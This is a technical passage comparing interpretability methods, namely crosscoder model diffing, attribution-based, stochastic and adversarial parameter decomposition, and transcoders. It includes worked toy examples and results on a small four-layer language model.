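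Farnik and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet compare their method with transcoders fairly. In their view, a transcoder latent indicates that a layer performs some computation related to a concept, while their method identifies which few input features produced an output feature. Their method covers one MLP layer at a time, and they left proper interpretation of the connections to later work. Although the layer between the two SAEs is the model's own, the method misses whatever the SAEs fail to reconstruct.

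### Crosscoders for comparing models

A crosscoder can also give two models one set of latents, which is useful for finding out what fine-tuning changed. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, and the lengths of a latent's two decoder vectors show where it belongs:

$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d^{\,\text{tuned}}_i\rVert}{\lVert d^{\,\text{tuned}}_i\rVert + \lVert d^{\,\text{base}}_i\rVert}.$$

A value near 1 suggests that only the fine-tuned model has the feature, a value near 0 suggests that only the base model has it, and a value near ½ suggests that both do. Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model using a million latents. Each model had between four and five thousand latents that the other lacked, and the researchers couldn't readily interpret most of them.

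Training can distort this comparison in both directions. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) notes that the loss favours shared latents because they reduce the error for both models. The usual penalty on the sum of activations can make shared features look exclusive to one model, so *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) avoids it. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that exclusive latents tend to be more polysemantic and to fire more often.

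The bias toward shared latents is a particular problem when fine-tuning is narrow and changes little. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserved 80% of the latents for differences between the models and added a loss term for the differences themselves:

$$\big\lVert (a^{\text{tuned}} - a^{\text{base}}) - (W^{\text{tuned}}_{\text{dec}} - W^{\text{base}}_{\text{dec}})\,z_\Delta\big\rVert^2.$$

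Here $z_\Delta$ contains only the reserved latents. The method found latents related to the new behaviour in all ten fine-tuned models tested, while the best earlier crosscoder did so in six. In a comparison between a model and an identical copy, all the reserved latents had $R_i$ between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method produced no false differences in that test. Some of the ten successes were less clear than others. In a model that had learned to like cats from lists of numbers, changing the latent had only weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts.

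These latents describe changes in the model's representations, not the weight changes that caused them. One of the fine-tuned models had learned the false claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. When Kassem and colleagues added the latent's direction to the base model's activations, the base model also endorsed the claim, although its weights were unchanged. The crosscoder reads one middle layer, and the weight change that shifted that layer's activations could be in any earlier layer. Barez and colleagues add that fine-tuning may rotate the direction of an existing feature, which current dictionaries can't distinguish from learning a new one.

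Barez and colleagues also describe a method by Hu and colleagues that comes closer to capturing the computation. It uses transcoders to learn a correction that can be added to the base model's MLP layer to make it behave like the fine-tuned model's layer. The correction approximates the change in the layer's function, but like any transcoder it has its own weights, which don't have to match the difference between the two models' weights.

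## Three features in a two-by-two matrix: when parts must sum to the weights

A transcoder's latents don't have to add up to a fixed total, so it can gain latents whenever they lower its loss. Parameter decomposition lacks this freedom because the parts it learns must add up to the network's weights. This requirement assumes that networks store their mechanisms as parts that sum to the weights, and a two-by-two matrix can show where that assumption could fail.

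### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

Braun and colleagues called their method attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). It treats all the weights of a network as one long vector $\theta^*$ and looks for parts $P_1, \ldots, P_C$, each a vector of the same length. Each part should be simple, which means that its matrices have low rank and lie in few layers. With $f(x;\theta)$ as the network's output on input $x$, the demands on the sum and on the number of parts are

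$$\sum_{c} P_c = \theta^*, \qquad f\Big(x;\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{top-}k(x)} P_c\Big) \approx f(x;\theta^*).$$

For each batch of inputs, APD runs the original network and uses gradients to estimate how much each part contributes to the output. It then runs the network with only the parts with the highest estimates and adjusts them so that the two outputs match. A second loss term pulls the sum of all the parts toward $\theta^*$, and a third penalises the singular values of the active parts' matrices, which lowers their rank.

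Braun and colleagues tested APD on networks simple enough for them to know the right answer. One of these squeezes five numbers into two and then tries to recover them:

$$\hat x = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx+b).$$

$W$ has two rows and five columns, so the five features share a plane. When only the third input is nonzero, $Wx$ involves only the third column. The natural parts are therefore five matrices, each with one column of $W$ and zeros elsewhere. They sum to $W$, each has rank one, and an input with one feature needs only one of them. APD found parts with almost exactly the right directions (average cosine similarity 0.998), but they were about 11% too short. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix, could have produced at most two parts. APD was hard to train even on a network this small.

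Requiring the parts to sum to the weights is a weak condition by itself. Braun and colleagues imagine expert networks, each good at one task but unrelated to anything inside the original network. If one more part contains the original weights minus all the experts, the parts sum correctly, and a single expert is enough for each input. To exclude such cases, they also require that the parts not needed on an input can be removed in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output. In the example, an expert plus half of the leftover part would produce nonsense. APD can't check every combination, so it relies on its gradient estimates.

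### Stochastic parameter decomposition

Each APD part has as many numbers as the whole network, and the results depended heavily on the choice of $k$. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed both problems. Their method, SPD, splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}.$$

A subcomponent of a 768 by 3,072 matrix needs 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers, while the full matrix has 2,359,296. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns.

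Instead of fixing how many to keep, SPD trains a small network for each subcomponent to predict its causal importance $g_c(x)$, a number from 0 to 1. During training, it multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between its importance and 1:

$$W'(x) = \sum_c m_c(x)\,u_c v_c^{\top}, \qquad m_c(x)\in[g_c(x),\,1].$$

A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays in full, and one with an importance of 0 can disappear partly or completely. Training rewards outputs that stay close to the original whatever random numbers are drawn, and a penalty pushes the importances toward zero. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* compares this to Jenga, in which players remove blocks from a tower without toppling it. The set of unrelated experts would fail here because the leftover part would often be only partly present.

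Bushnaq and colleagues made the five-feature network slightly harder to decompose by inserting a two-by-two identity matrix between $W$ and $W^{\top}$. The identity leaves every vector unchanged, but all five features pass through it. SPD had 20 subcomponents available for each matrix. It used five for $W$, one per feature, and only two for the identity, the smallest number of rank-one matrices that can sum to it. In a larger version, with 40 features in ten dimensions, SPD used ten for the identity, while APD failed on these models.

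A transcoder trained on the same identity matrix could have a latent for each feature and more for narrower features, because each extra latent can make its code sparser or more accurate. Bushnaq and colleagues take the result to show that parameter decomposition avoids feature splitting, at least for a linear map.

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, tried SPD on GPT-2 small with two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf. They found 96 active subcomponents. In the first MLP layer, one was active only on "Woods", and two others only on "obe" and "Bryant". They then removed each athlete's directions from GPT-2's own weights. This made the correct sport much less likely in that athlete's sentence and had far less effect on the other sentence. After the golf edit, the model could still complete "The most famous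 athlete in golf is" with Tiger Woods.

Christensen and Smith acknowledge a risk in using so little text. Most of the subcomponents have no role in the two sentences, so training can write a computation into them that GPT-2 doesn't perform. To discourage this, the researchers replaced only a random selection of the matrices at a time and left the rest of the model intact.

### The form that transcoders share

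SPD and transcoders look quite different, but the same formula describes both. In a ReLU transcoder, let $s_i(x)$ be 1 when latent $i$ is active and 0 when it isn't. The latent's activation is then $s_i(x)(e_i\cdot x+b_i)$, and the transcoder's output is

$$\mathrm{TC}(x) = \Big(\sum_i s_i(x)\,d_i e_i^{\top}\Big)x + \sum_i s_i(x)\,b_i d_i + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Apart from the offsets, this is a sum of rank-one matrices that the input switches on and off. An SPD matrix has the same form, with $u_c$ in place of the decoder vector $d_i$ and $v_c$ in place of the encoder vector $e_i$. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, conclude from this correspondence that a transcoder is a parameter decomposition method. The differences are in the switches and the sum:

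| | ReLU transcoder | SPD |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-one piece | $d_i e_i^{\top}$ | $u_c v_c^{\top}$ |
| Possible switch settings | 0 or 1 | anything from $g_c(x)$ to 1 |
| What determines the switch | whether $e_i\cdot x+b_i$ is positive | a separate network's prediction of whether the model's output needs the piece |
| What the pieces replace | a whole MLP layer | one weight matrix |
| Sum with every switch on | $\sum_i d_i e_i^{\top}$, which matches nothing in the network | the original matrix $W$ |

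Unlike a latent, a subcomponent can respond strongly to an input and still have no importance, because later layers may ignore what it writes.

The last row matters most for whether the pieces belong to the network. With every switch on, SPD returns the original model, up to a small training error. Christensen and Smith point out that this limits how far the method can drift toward another way of producing the same outputs. In a transcoder for GPT-2 small, turning on all 24,576 latents gives a 768-by-768 matrix that has never been used to process text. The closest equivalent in a ReLU layer would be $W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}$, the map the layer would apply if all its neurons were active, but the transcoder's training never uses these matrices.

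### Gated layers as decompositions of bilinear ones

Having switched rank-one pieces with a meaningful sum is less special than it may seem. Guy Dar, in *Brain Dump on Parameter Decompositions, Transcoders, etc*, observes that the gated MLP layers in models such as Llama already have this form. Their nonlinearity, SiLU, multiplies a number $g$ by $s(g)$, where $s$ is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1. The layer can therefore be written as

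$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_k s(w^{\text{gate}}_k\cdot x)\,\big(w^{\text{gate}}_k\cdot x\big)\big(w^{\text{up}}_k\cdot x\big)\,w^{\text{down}}_k.$$

The sigmoid acts as a switch. If $w^{\text{gate}}_k\cdot x$ is 2, the switch is at about 0.88, and if it is −2, the switch is at about 0.12. With every switch at 1, what remains is a bilinear layer, which multiplies two linear functions of the input and has no other nonlinearity. A gated layer therefore has the same relation to a bilinear layer with the same weights as SPD's masked matrix has to the original one. (The pieces here are rank-one tensors, the three-dimensional equivalent of rank-one matrices, because $x$ enters twice.)

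In *Appendix to "Brain Dump on Parameter Decompositions, Transcoders, etc."*, Dar also proves a connection between the two layers' outputs. He multiplies an input $x$ by a very large number, so that nearly every switch is fully on or fully off. Replacing $x$ with $-x$ reverses all the switches but leaves each product of two linear functions unchanged. The gated outputs for $x$ and $-x$ therefore add up to the bilinear output, and at least one of them must be at least half as long as the bilinear output. A direction that strongly affects the bilinear layer thus keeps at least half its strength in the gated one. The proof requires inputs of unlimited size, which most models don't have.

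From this, Dar suggests running SPD's training on the gated layer itself, as a decomposition of its bilinear counterpart, or starting new decompositions and transcoders from copies of the original weights. He stresses that he has tested none of these proposals. (Shabalin and Piotrowski later tried starting transcoders from neuron weights.)

The comparison also shows that an exact sum is informative only if the total is what researchers want to explain. Llama's neurons sum exactly to a bilinear layer, but nobody trained that layer, and the switches weren't trained to be sparse. Dar notes that whether parts count as faithful in this sense depends on how one writes the weights.

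### The two-by-two example

Stefan Heimersheim, who helped develop APD, has asked whether its central assumption holds in real networks. His counterexample is the matrix

$$M = \begin{pmatrix}5&0\\0&5\end{pmatrix} = 5I,$$

which makes every vector in the plane five times longer. The network uses the plane to represent three features, with directions 120 degrees apart:

$$v_1=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad v_2=\begin{pmatrix}-0.5\\0.866\end{pmatrix},\qquad v_3=\begin{pmatrix}-0.5\\-0.866\end{pmatrix}.$$

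It seems natural to give each feature its own part, $5\,v_iv_i^{\top}$, which reads the feature and writes it back five times as strong. But the three parts sum to too much:

$$5\,v_1v_1^{\top}+5\,v_2v_2^{\top}+5\,v_3v_3^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix}7.5&0\\0&7.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Lowering the strength of each part from 5 to $10/3$ corrects the sum but weakens the individual parts. The right output for $v_1$ is $5v_1$:

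| Strength of each part | Sum of the parts | Output for $v_1$ from its own part | Output for $v_1$ from all three parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $7.5I$ | $5v_1$ | $7.5v_1$ |
| $10/3$ | $5I$ | $3.33v_1$ | $5v_1$ |

After the correction, each part alone returns only two thirds of its feature's output. When $v_1$ is present, the other third comes from the parts for $v_2$ and $v_3$, which respond to $v_1$ because the directions overlap. All three parts are therefore needed even when only one feature is present.

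Heimersheim could find no other split that made sense, and in fact no exact one exists. If the part for $v_1$ could always be removed without changing the output when only $v_2$ or only $v_3$ is present, it would have to send both of these vectors to zero. But every vector in the plane is a combination of $v_2$ and $v_3$, so the part would send everything to zero, including $v_1$.

A transcoder with three latents avoids this problem if it has encoder vectors $v_i$, decoder vectors $5v_i$ and no offsets. For the input $v_1$, the three dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so one latent fires and the output is exactly $5v_1$. When the features occur one at a time, this transcoder is exact and as sparse as possible. However, its rank-one matrices sum to $7.5I$ rather than the original $5I$, and it has three thresholds, whereas the original matrix has none.

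APD would treat $5I$ as a single part, which Heimersheim thinks is right. The matrix has four entries, while three rank-one parts take twelve numbers to write down, and each further feature in the plane would add more. SPD's result on the hidden identity matrix is the same case with five features. The five-feature matrix $W$ was easier to split because each feature had its own input coordinate, so the features overlapped only after $W$ acted on them.

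### Removing a part by editing the weights

Heimersheim distinguishes two conditions that the sum requirement can obscure. The weaker one, a test of mechanistic faithfulness that he credits to Lucius Bushnaq, requires every removal of parts from the decomposition to match some edit of the original weights. The stronger one, weight linearity, also requires those edits to be additive.

Suppose that a network has mechanisms A, B and C. The weaker condition says that some set of weights $\theta_{AB}$ leaves A and B working without C, and likewise for every other combination. It doesn't say how these sets of weights relate to one another. Weight linearity adds that

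$$\theta_{ABC} = \theta_{AB}+\theta_C = \theta_A+\theta_B+\theta_C.$$

Two mechanisms in a single neuron can each be removable by a weight edit even though their weights and offsets don't sum to the neuron's. Take $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$, where the inputs $a$ and $b$ never occur together. Setting the weight on $b$ to zero leaves $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-1)$, and setting the weight on $a$ to zero leaves $\mathrm{ReLU}(b-1)$. Adding the weights and offsets of these two edited neurons gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-2)$, which outputs 0 when $a$ is 2, while the original outputs 1. Both mechanisms need the same offset, and the sum counts it twice. APD and SPD avoid this particular problem by treating all the offsets as one part that is always on.

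The three-latent transcoder fails even the weaker condition. Without its first latent, it would send $v_1$ to zero and still multiply $v_2$ and $v_3$ by five. No two-by-two matrix can do this, because any matrix that multiplies $v_2$ and $v_3$ by five must also multiply $v_1$ by five, since $v_1 = -v_2-v_3$. Researchers could still insert the altered output into the network's activations, but they could do that with any substitute layer, so it is not evidence about the network's weights.

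Heimersheim suspects that transcoders fail this condition in general, though he hasn't shown it. He is probably wrong about the many latents that Shabalin and Piotrowski found to be near copies of single neurons, because deleting the neuron should have roughly the same effect as deleting the latent. His suspicion is more plausible for the other latents. However, a real MLP layer has two matrices and thousands of thresholds to edit, so the argument from the two-by-two matrix doesn't apply directly.

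Cao and colleagues tried such edits on GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-8B. They trained transcoders to reproduce single weight matrices, then subtracted some of the pieces $d_ie_i^{\top}$ from those matrices. They chose the pieces with the largest effect on one feature of a separately trained SAE. These edits were 2.5 to 4.3 times as selective for that feature as removing the same number of random pieces, so pieces can be useful for editing the weights even if they don't sum to them. The edits don't meet Heimersheim's condition, though, because subtracting a piece also changes the matrix's output on inputs where the latent would have been off.

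### Whether mechanisms add up

Weight linearity clearly holds in the five-feature network, where each entry of $W$ belongs to one feature. Heimersheim finds such cases unsatisfying because there is nothing to disentangle. He expects neurons in a realistic network to take part in several mechanisms.

His main reason for optimism is that the existing mathematical schemes for computing with more features than neurons add together the weights of many small circuits. If trained networks do something similar, the circuits' weights will sum to the network's. But no trained model is known to work this way.

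The doubt comes from the ReLU. When several inputs feed one neuron, its response to any of them depends on the others, which in effect move its threshold. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(2a+b-2)$ outputs 1 when $a$ and $b$ are both 1, but 0 if either weight is removed. A decomposition can handle this input by counting both weights as necessary. But if most neurons mix many inputs like this, few parts will ever be safe to remove. Heimersheim thinks a network's weights would have to be quite special to avoid this problem, though he says he is unsure which view is right.

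In an online discussion of *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, one reader argued that superposition makes the sum requirement a mistake, because if a network uses the same weights for several computations, the parts should sum to more than the weights. One of SPD's developers replied that circuits can interfere with one another and still have weights that add up to the network's weights, and that he had been unable to construct a general scheme in which they don't. He thinks superposition allows more features than dimensions, but not more circuits than weights. Having more weights than features doesn't guarantee that a matrix can be split into a part for each feature, though. $5I$ has four weights and only three features, but it can't be split this way because it does the same thing to all three.

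The reader and the developer also disagreed about whether a shared operation like this should be split. Their example was a toy network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. APD had split the network's output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ into about 100 parts, one for each function, which Bushnaq and colleagues attribute to a poor choice of $k$. SPD found 50 subcomponents that were active together on every input, in effect one large part. Both sets were trained to sum to the same matrix. The reader thought SPD's result revealed nothing about $W_{\text{out}}$. The developer answered that a network may well use its output matrix as a single map for everything, because reading out each circuit separately would add a lot of noise, and that a decomposition ought to show this.

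That answer is consistent, but then parameter decomposition won't identify which features pass through a shared map, and researchers would still need a dictionary of features to do so. The toy network is also weaker evidence than it first appeared, because Heimersheim and SPD's developers now doubt that it computes in superposition, the case in which weight linearity is most uncertain.

Cao and colleagues provide some evidence from language models that requiring parts to sum to the weights has drawbacks. When they added a loss for this, or one for surviving random removals, to their transcoders, the results generally got worse on many of their measures. These measures favor parts that are easy to interpret and allow selective edits, so they don't test whether the parts match the network's own mechanisms. An exact sum doesn't test this either, because it can be guaranteed by definition. VPD,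 the successor to SPD that Bushnaq and colleagues applied to a small language model, does this by adding a leftover part. The evidence therefore has to come from how the model behaves when the supposedly unneeded parts are removed.

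## Transcoders and parameter decomposition on one 67-million-parameter model

Any set of parts can be made to sum to a network's weights by adding a leftover part, so the case for a decomposition depends on what happens when researchers remove the parts that seem unneeded. Bushnaq and colleagues built this test into the training of adversarial parameter decomposition (abbreviated VPD because an earlier method was already called APD). *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* compares parameter decomposition with transcoders directly by applying VPD, per-layer transcoders and CLTs to the same language model. The same researchers, half of them at Goodfire, developed VPD and trained the transcoders they compared it with.

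The model is a four-layer transformer trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text. About 28 million of its 67 million weights lie outside the table of token vectors, and VPD decomposes the 24 matrices that contain them.

### Random and adversarial masks

VPD keeps SPD's rank-one subcomponents and their causal importances $g_c$, which a single network now predicts at every token. It also gives each matrix a leftover part,

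$$\Delta = W - \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top},$$

which makes the sum exact. The leftover always has an importance of 0, so the model should be able to do without it on every input.

During training, each token passes through a masked version of the matrix:

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\,u_c v_c^{\top} + m_\Delta\,\Delta, \qquad m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c,$$

where $r_c$ is a number from 0 to 1. For example, a subcomponent with an importance of 0.25 and an $r_c$ of 0.4 keeps $0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.4 = 0.55$ of its strength. In SPD, Bushnaq and colleagues used only random values of $r_c$, whereas VPD also searches for the values that damage the output most.

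Random draws can miss serious flaws. Suppose 100 subcomponents have an importance of 0 on some input, and half of them raise a certain output by 1 while the other half lower it by 1. At full strength they cancel out. Random values of $r_c$ typically leave an error of about 3, but a search can produce an error of 50 by keeping every subcomponent that raises the output and removing every one that lowers it. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without the search, an adversary could make the resulting decompositions produce worse-than-random output.

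The loss has five terms. The first two measure output error as KL divergence from the original model.

| Term | What it penalises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | output error under the most damaging masks found | 0.5 |
| Stochastic reconstruction | output error under random masks | 0.5 |
| Importance minimality | importances above zero | 0.0002 |
| Frequency minimality | subcomponents that are important on many tokens | 0.0001 |
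| Leftover size | the squared entries of $\Delta$ | 10 million |

Frequency minimality is included because a rank-one matrix can still combine unrelated mechanisms. If two mechanisms read along the same vector $v$, their sum $(u_A+u_B)v^{\top}$ also has rank one. If each is needed on four tokens in a batch, and never on the same token, the importance penalty is 8 whether they are separate or combined. The frequency term multiplies each subcomponent's total importance $s$ by $\log_2(1+s)$, which gives $8\log_2 9 \approx 25.4$ for the combination and $2 \times 4\log_2 5 \approx 18.6$ for two separate subcomponents. Even with this term, Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some subcomponents have two unrelated functions, depending on whether the input points along the read vector or against it.

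### Removing parts in any combination

Under VPD's standard for mechanistic faithfulness, every subset of parts that includes the important ones must reproduce the original output. A weaker rule would require only one check, with all the unimportant parts removed together. The unrelated expert networks that Braun and colleagues imagined would pass this weaker check. Bushnaq and colleagues give a similar counterexample, a lookup table in which each part reproduces the output for one input and a final part corrects the sum.

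For a simple version, take a network whose only weight is 2, and a dataset of three inputs. The lookup table has three parts, each with a weight of 2, and a fourth part of −4. On the first input, only the first part has any importance:

| Parts present | Total weight |
|---|---|
| First part alone | 2 |
| All four parts | 2 |
| First and second parts | 4 |
| First and fourth parts | −2 |

The table passes if the unimportant parts are all absent or all present, but fails with other combinations. The same rule counts parts that cancel each other out as important, because researchers can remove such a pair together but not one at a time.

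The stricter rule also lets explanations of single inputs add up. If the parts in $S_1$ explain the output on $x_1$, and those in $S_2$ explain the output on $x_2$, then the two sets together should still work on both:

$$f\Big(x_1;\sum_{i\in S_1\cup S_2}P_i\Big)\approx f(x_1;\theta^*), \qquad f\Big(x_2;\sum_{i\in S_1\cup S_2}P_i\Big)\approx f(x_2;\theta^*).$$

In the lookup table, the parts for the first two inputs have a combined weight of 4, which is wrong for both.

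Nobody can check every combination, and Bushnaq and colleagues argue that passing every check would be too much to ask. Even in a good decomposition, inactive circuits may add a little noise that normally cancels out, like the 100 subcomponents above. They therefore require the search to use the same values of $r_c$ for every passage in a batch, so that it has to find flaws that many passages share. They then measured how much damage the search did on 128 passages as they gave it more steps:

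| Search steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

The vocabulary has 50,277 tokens, so a model that gave them all equal probability would have a divergence of at most $\ln 50{,}277 \approx 10.8$. After 160 steps, the masked model's divergence is much higher, even though the search can weaken only parts that VPD has marked as less than fully important. Bushnaq and colleagues think that better search methods in training could make the decomposition considerably more robust. They suggest that, for practical purposes, it should withstand the removals researchers are likely to make. They don't know how much robustness local explanations need in order to add up, so the test has no clear threshold for passing.

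### About 10,000 subcomponents in use

Bushnaq and colleagues gave VPD 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were in use at the end of training. On an average token, 205 had an importance above zero. Nearly half of those 205 were in the last layer, whereas Lange and colleagues found that CLTs for GPT-2 small had the most active latents in the first layer.

If VPD has identified what the model needs, those 205 subcomponents should perform about as well as the whole model. The last column below shows how much of the original training compute the model had used when it first reached the same loss.

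| What remains | Loss | Equivalent share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the leftover | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Subcomponents under random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The supposedly sufficient subcomponents therefore perform like the model did early in its training. Partly removing the other subcomponents with random masks does less damage than removing them completely, so some of them must still be useful. For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues cite an SAE with 16 million latents that reached 10% on this measure when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4, though the measure may not be comparable between such different models.

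### Three ways to count sparsity

To compare VPD with transcoders, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers at once and measured how much the loss rose at a given sparsity. Counting active units fairly is difficult because the units differ in size and in how much of the model they cover. A per-layer transcoder latent has $2 \times 768 = 1{,}536$ weights and affects one layer. A CLT latent that reads at the first layer has one encoder and four decoders, totaling 3,840 weights. A VPD subcomponent in an MLP matrix also has 3,840 weights but covers only one of the layer's two matrices.

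They therefore used three counts. If every transcoder layer and every weight matrix had 16 active units, the counts would be:

| Count | Per-layer transcoders | CLT | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active units per transcoder layer or weight matrix | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Active units behind one MLP output | 16 | 16 to 64, depending on the layer | 32 |
| Active weights in all four MLP layers | 98,304 | 172,032 | 491,520 |

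VPD increased loss less than either kind of transcoder on all three counts. This is most impressive for the number of active weights, where VPD's large units are a disadvantage.

The two methods were trained very differently, though. The transcoders were trained to match each MLP layer's output, while VPD was trained to preserve the model's final output, which is much closer to what the comparison measures. VPD also used about 13 billion training tokens (400,000 batches of 64 passages, each 512 tokens long), compared with 500 million for each transcoder run.

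VPD also uses more information to select which parts to keep. Whether a transcoder latent fires depends only on one layer's input at one token. VPD predicts importances with an eight-layer transformer that has roughly 540 million weights, about eight times as many as the model under study. This transformer takes in the original model's activations at every layer and at both earlier and later tokens, which may let VPD use fewer active units than a method with only local information.

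### Matched training and three replacement protocols

Because the objectives differed, Bushnaq and colleagues trained additional transcoders to preserve the final output, using the same divergence as VPD. They also had to decide what each transcoder should read when several layers are replaced at once. Under the clean-input protocol, every transcoder reads the original model's activations. Under the error-propagating protocol, each transcoder reads a residual stream that earlier transcoders have altered. The single-layer protocol replaces only one layer at a time.

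A transcoder would do equally well under all three if it copied its layer perfectly, but not if it had learned to compensate for other transcoders' errors. For example, if an earlier transcoder always outputs 9 when it should output 10, a later one can learn to add the missing 1. With a clean input of 10, it would still add 1 and overshoot.

The table shows the increase in loss for per-layer transcoders and for VPD, using all the subcomponents with an importance above 0:

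| Method and training protocol | Tested under the same protocol | Tested under a different one |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders, clean-input | 0.18 at best | about 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders, error-propagating | 0.32 at best | about 1.6–2.2 |
| Transcoders, single-layer | about 0.13–0.19 | about 0.56–0.99 with all four in place |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 under every protocol | 0.32–0.42 under every protocol |

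VPD no longer beats transcoders when their training matches the test conditions. With 16 active latents, the clean-input transcoders raised the loss by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. But these transcoders performed badly under the error-propagating protocol, while VPD's results changed little. CLTs showed the same pattern as per-layer transcoders.

Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that these transcoders had learned to function together as a replacement model instead of copying the individual layers. The evidence is strong, but it doesn't apply equally to all transcoders. The largest failures come from transcoders trained on the model's final output with all four transcoders in place. Ordinary transcoders are trained to match their own layer's output on real inputs, so they can't learn to function together in this way.

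VPD's stability is also partly due to its training. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that the random and adversarial masks used in training produce many patterns of partial removal, including some that resemble each protocol. A transcoder trained on a mixture of protocols might also have been stable, but they didn't try this. The VPD figures are hard to reconcile with the previous table, where masking all 24 matrices raised the loss by only 0.23. Masking just the MLP matrices should raise it less, so the two evaluations presumably differ in some other way.

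### A different class of functions

Bushnaq and colleagues also have a theoretical explanation for the transcoders' failures. A transcoder is wider than the MLP layer it replaces and often uses a different nonlinearity, so it can perform computations that the original architecture couldn't perform with any weights. Researchers therefore have to know roughly how the network computes before they can choose a suitable substitute. Heimersheim's two-by-two matrix and its three-latent transcoder are a simple example.

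VPD's parts, by contrast, are pieces of the original matrices. Any combination of them gives weights that fit into the original model. The researchers think this lets them learn the form of the network's computation from the network itself.

This argument is convincing for the parts, but less so for the choice of when to use them. The masked model applies different weights at different tokens, which the original architecture can't do with one fixed set of weights. The network that makes this choice is itself a large learned substitute. As the lookup table shows, a wrong choice can still produce the right output, so adversarial tests are needed even when the method stays within the original architecture.

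VPD also requires rank-one pieces and penalises using them often, because these choices seem to favour simple parts. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled measure of how simple a part's computation is, and no reason to think their choices are the best.

### Interpretability, splitting and repeatability

The researchers used intruder detection to compare how interpretable VPD subcomponents and transcoder latents are. They gave a language model a set of passages that activate a unit, plus one that doesn't, and had it pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. VPD subcomponents scored about as well as latents from ordinary transcoders and better than latents from transcoders trained on the final output, but only after the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. Including these made the scores much worse. The cutoff seems reasonable because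 it raised the loss only from 2.94 to 2.95.

VPD showed less feature splitting than the transcoders. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number that fired at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of transcoder latents in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. The any-combination rule helps explain this, because if VPD split one mechanism into many narrow versions, masks would often switch on several at once and make the output too large.

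To check that the extra latents were narrower versions of old ones, the researchers compared the output vectors of small and large dictionaries and counted a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match. In the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57.0% of latents had more than one match in a transcoder eight times as large. For VPD, the figure was 2.7%.

That 2.7% is less impressive than it looks, because VPD subcomponents often have no good match at all in another run. The researchers measured this by training each method with five random seeds and averaging the cosine similarity between each unit and its closest counterpart in another run:

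| Method | Average similarity to the closest match |
|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoder, usual training | 0.81 |
| CLT, usual training | 0.61 |
| VPD read vectors | 0.52 |
| VPD write vectors | 0.48 |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on the final output | 0.44 |
| CLT, trained on the final output | 0.35 |
| VPD subcomponents as whole matrices | 0.28 |

A typical write vector falls just short of the 0.5 needed for even one match. The number of subcomponents in use stays steady, and this is therefore better evidence against splitting than the 2.7% figure.

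The low agreement between runs is a concern for a method that aims to find a network's real mechanisms. The researchers note that VPD runs agree with each other slightly more than runs of transcoders with a similar objective do. They are unsure how much weight to give these scores, because a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, finding one wouldn't justify calling its parts *the* mechanisms of the network.

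### Attention across several heads

Transcoders leave attention patterns unexplained, but VPD decomposes the attention matrices in the same way as the others. With the query and key matrices both split into subcomponents, the score that head $h$ gives to token $s$ from token $t$ (before normalisation) becomes a sum over pairs:

$$\sum_{c,c'} (v_c\cdot x_t)\,\big(u_c^{h}\cdot R_{t-s}\,u_{c'}^{h}\big)\,(v_{c'}\cdot x_s).$$

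Here $c$ is a query subcomponent, $c'$ is a key subcomponent, and $R_{t-s}$ is a rotation that depends on the distance between the tokens. The middle factor is therefore fixed for any given distance, and researchers can calculate it from the weights. Each subcomponent covers all six heads of its layer, so a pair can describe a behaviour that several heads share.

One pair of query and key subcomponents in layer 1 (the second layer, counting from 0) makes the model attend to recent tokens. Both subcomponents are important on more than 96% of tokens. The behaviour is clearest in one head, which puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, but the pair contributes to other heads too. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had shown the behaviour. The same query subcomponent also pairs with a key subcomponent for punctuation, brackets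 and line breaks, which makes the model attend to the last boundary in the text.

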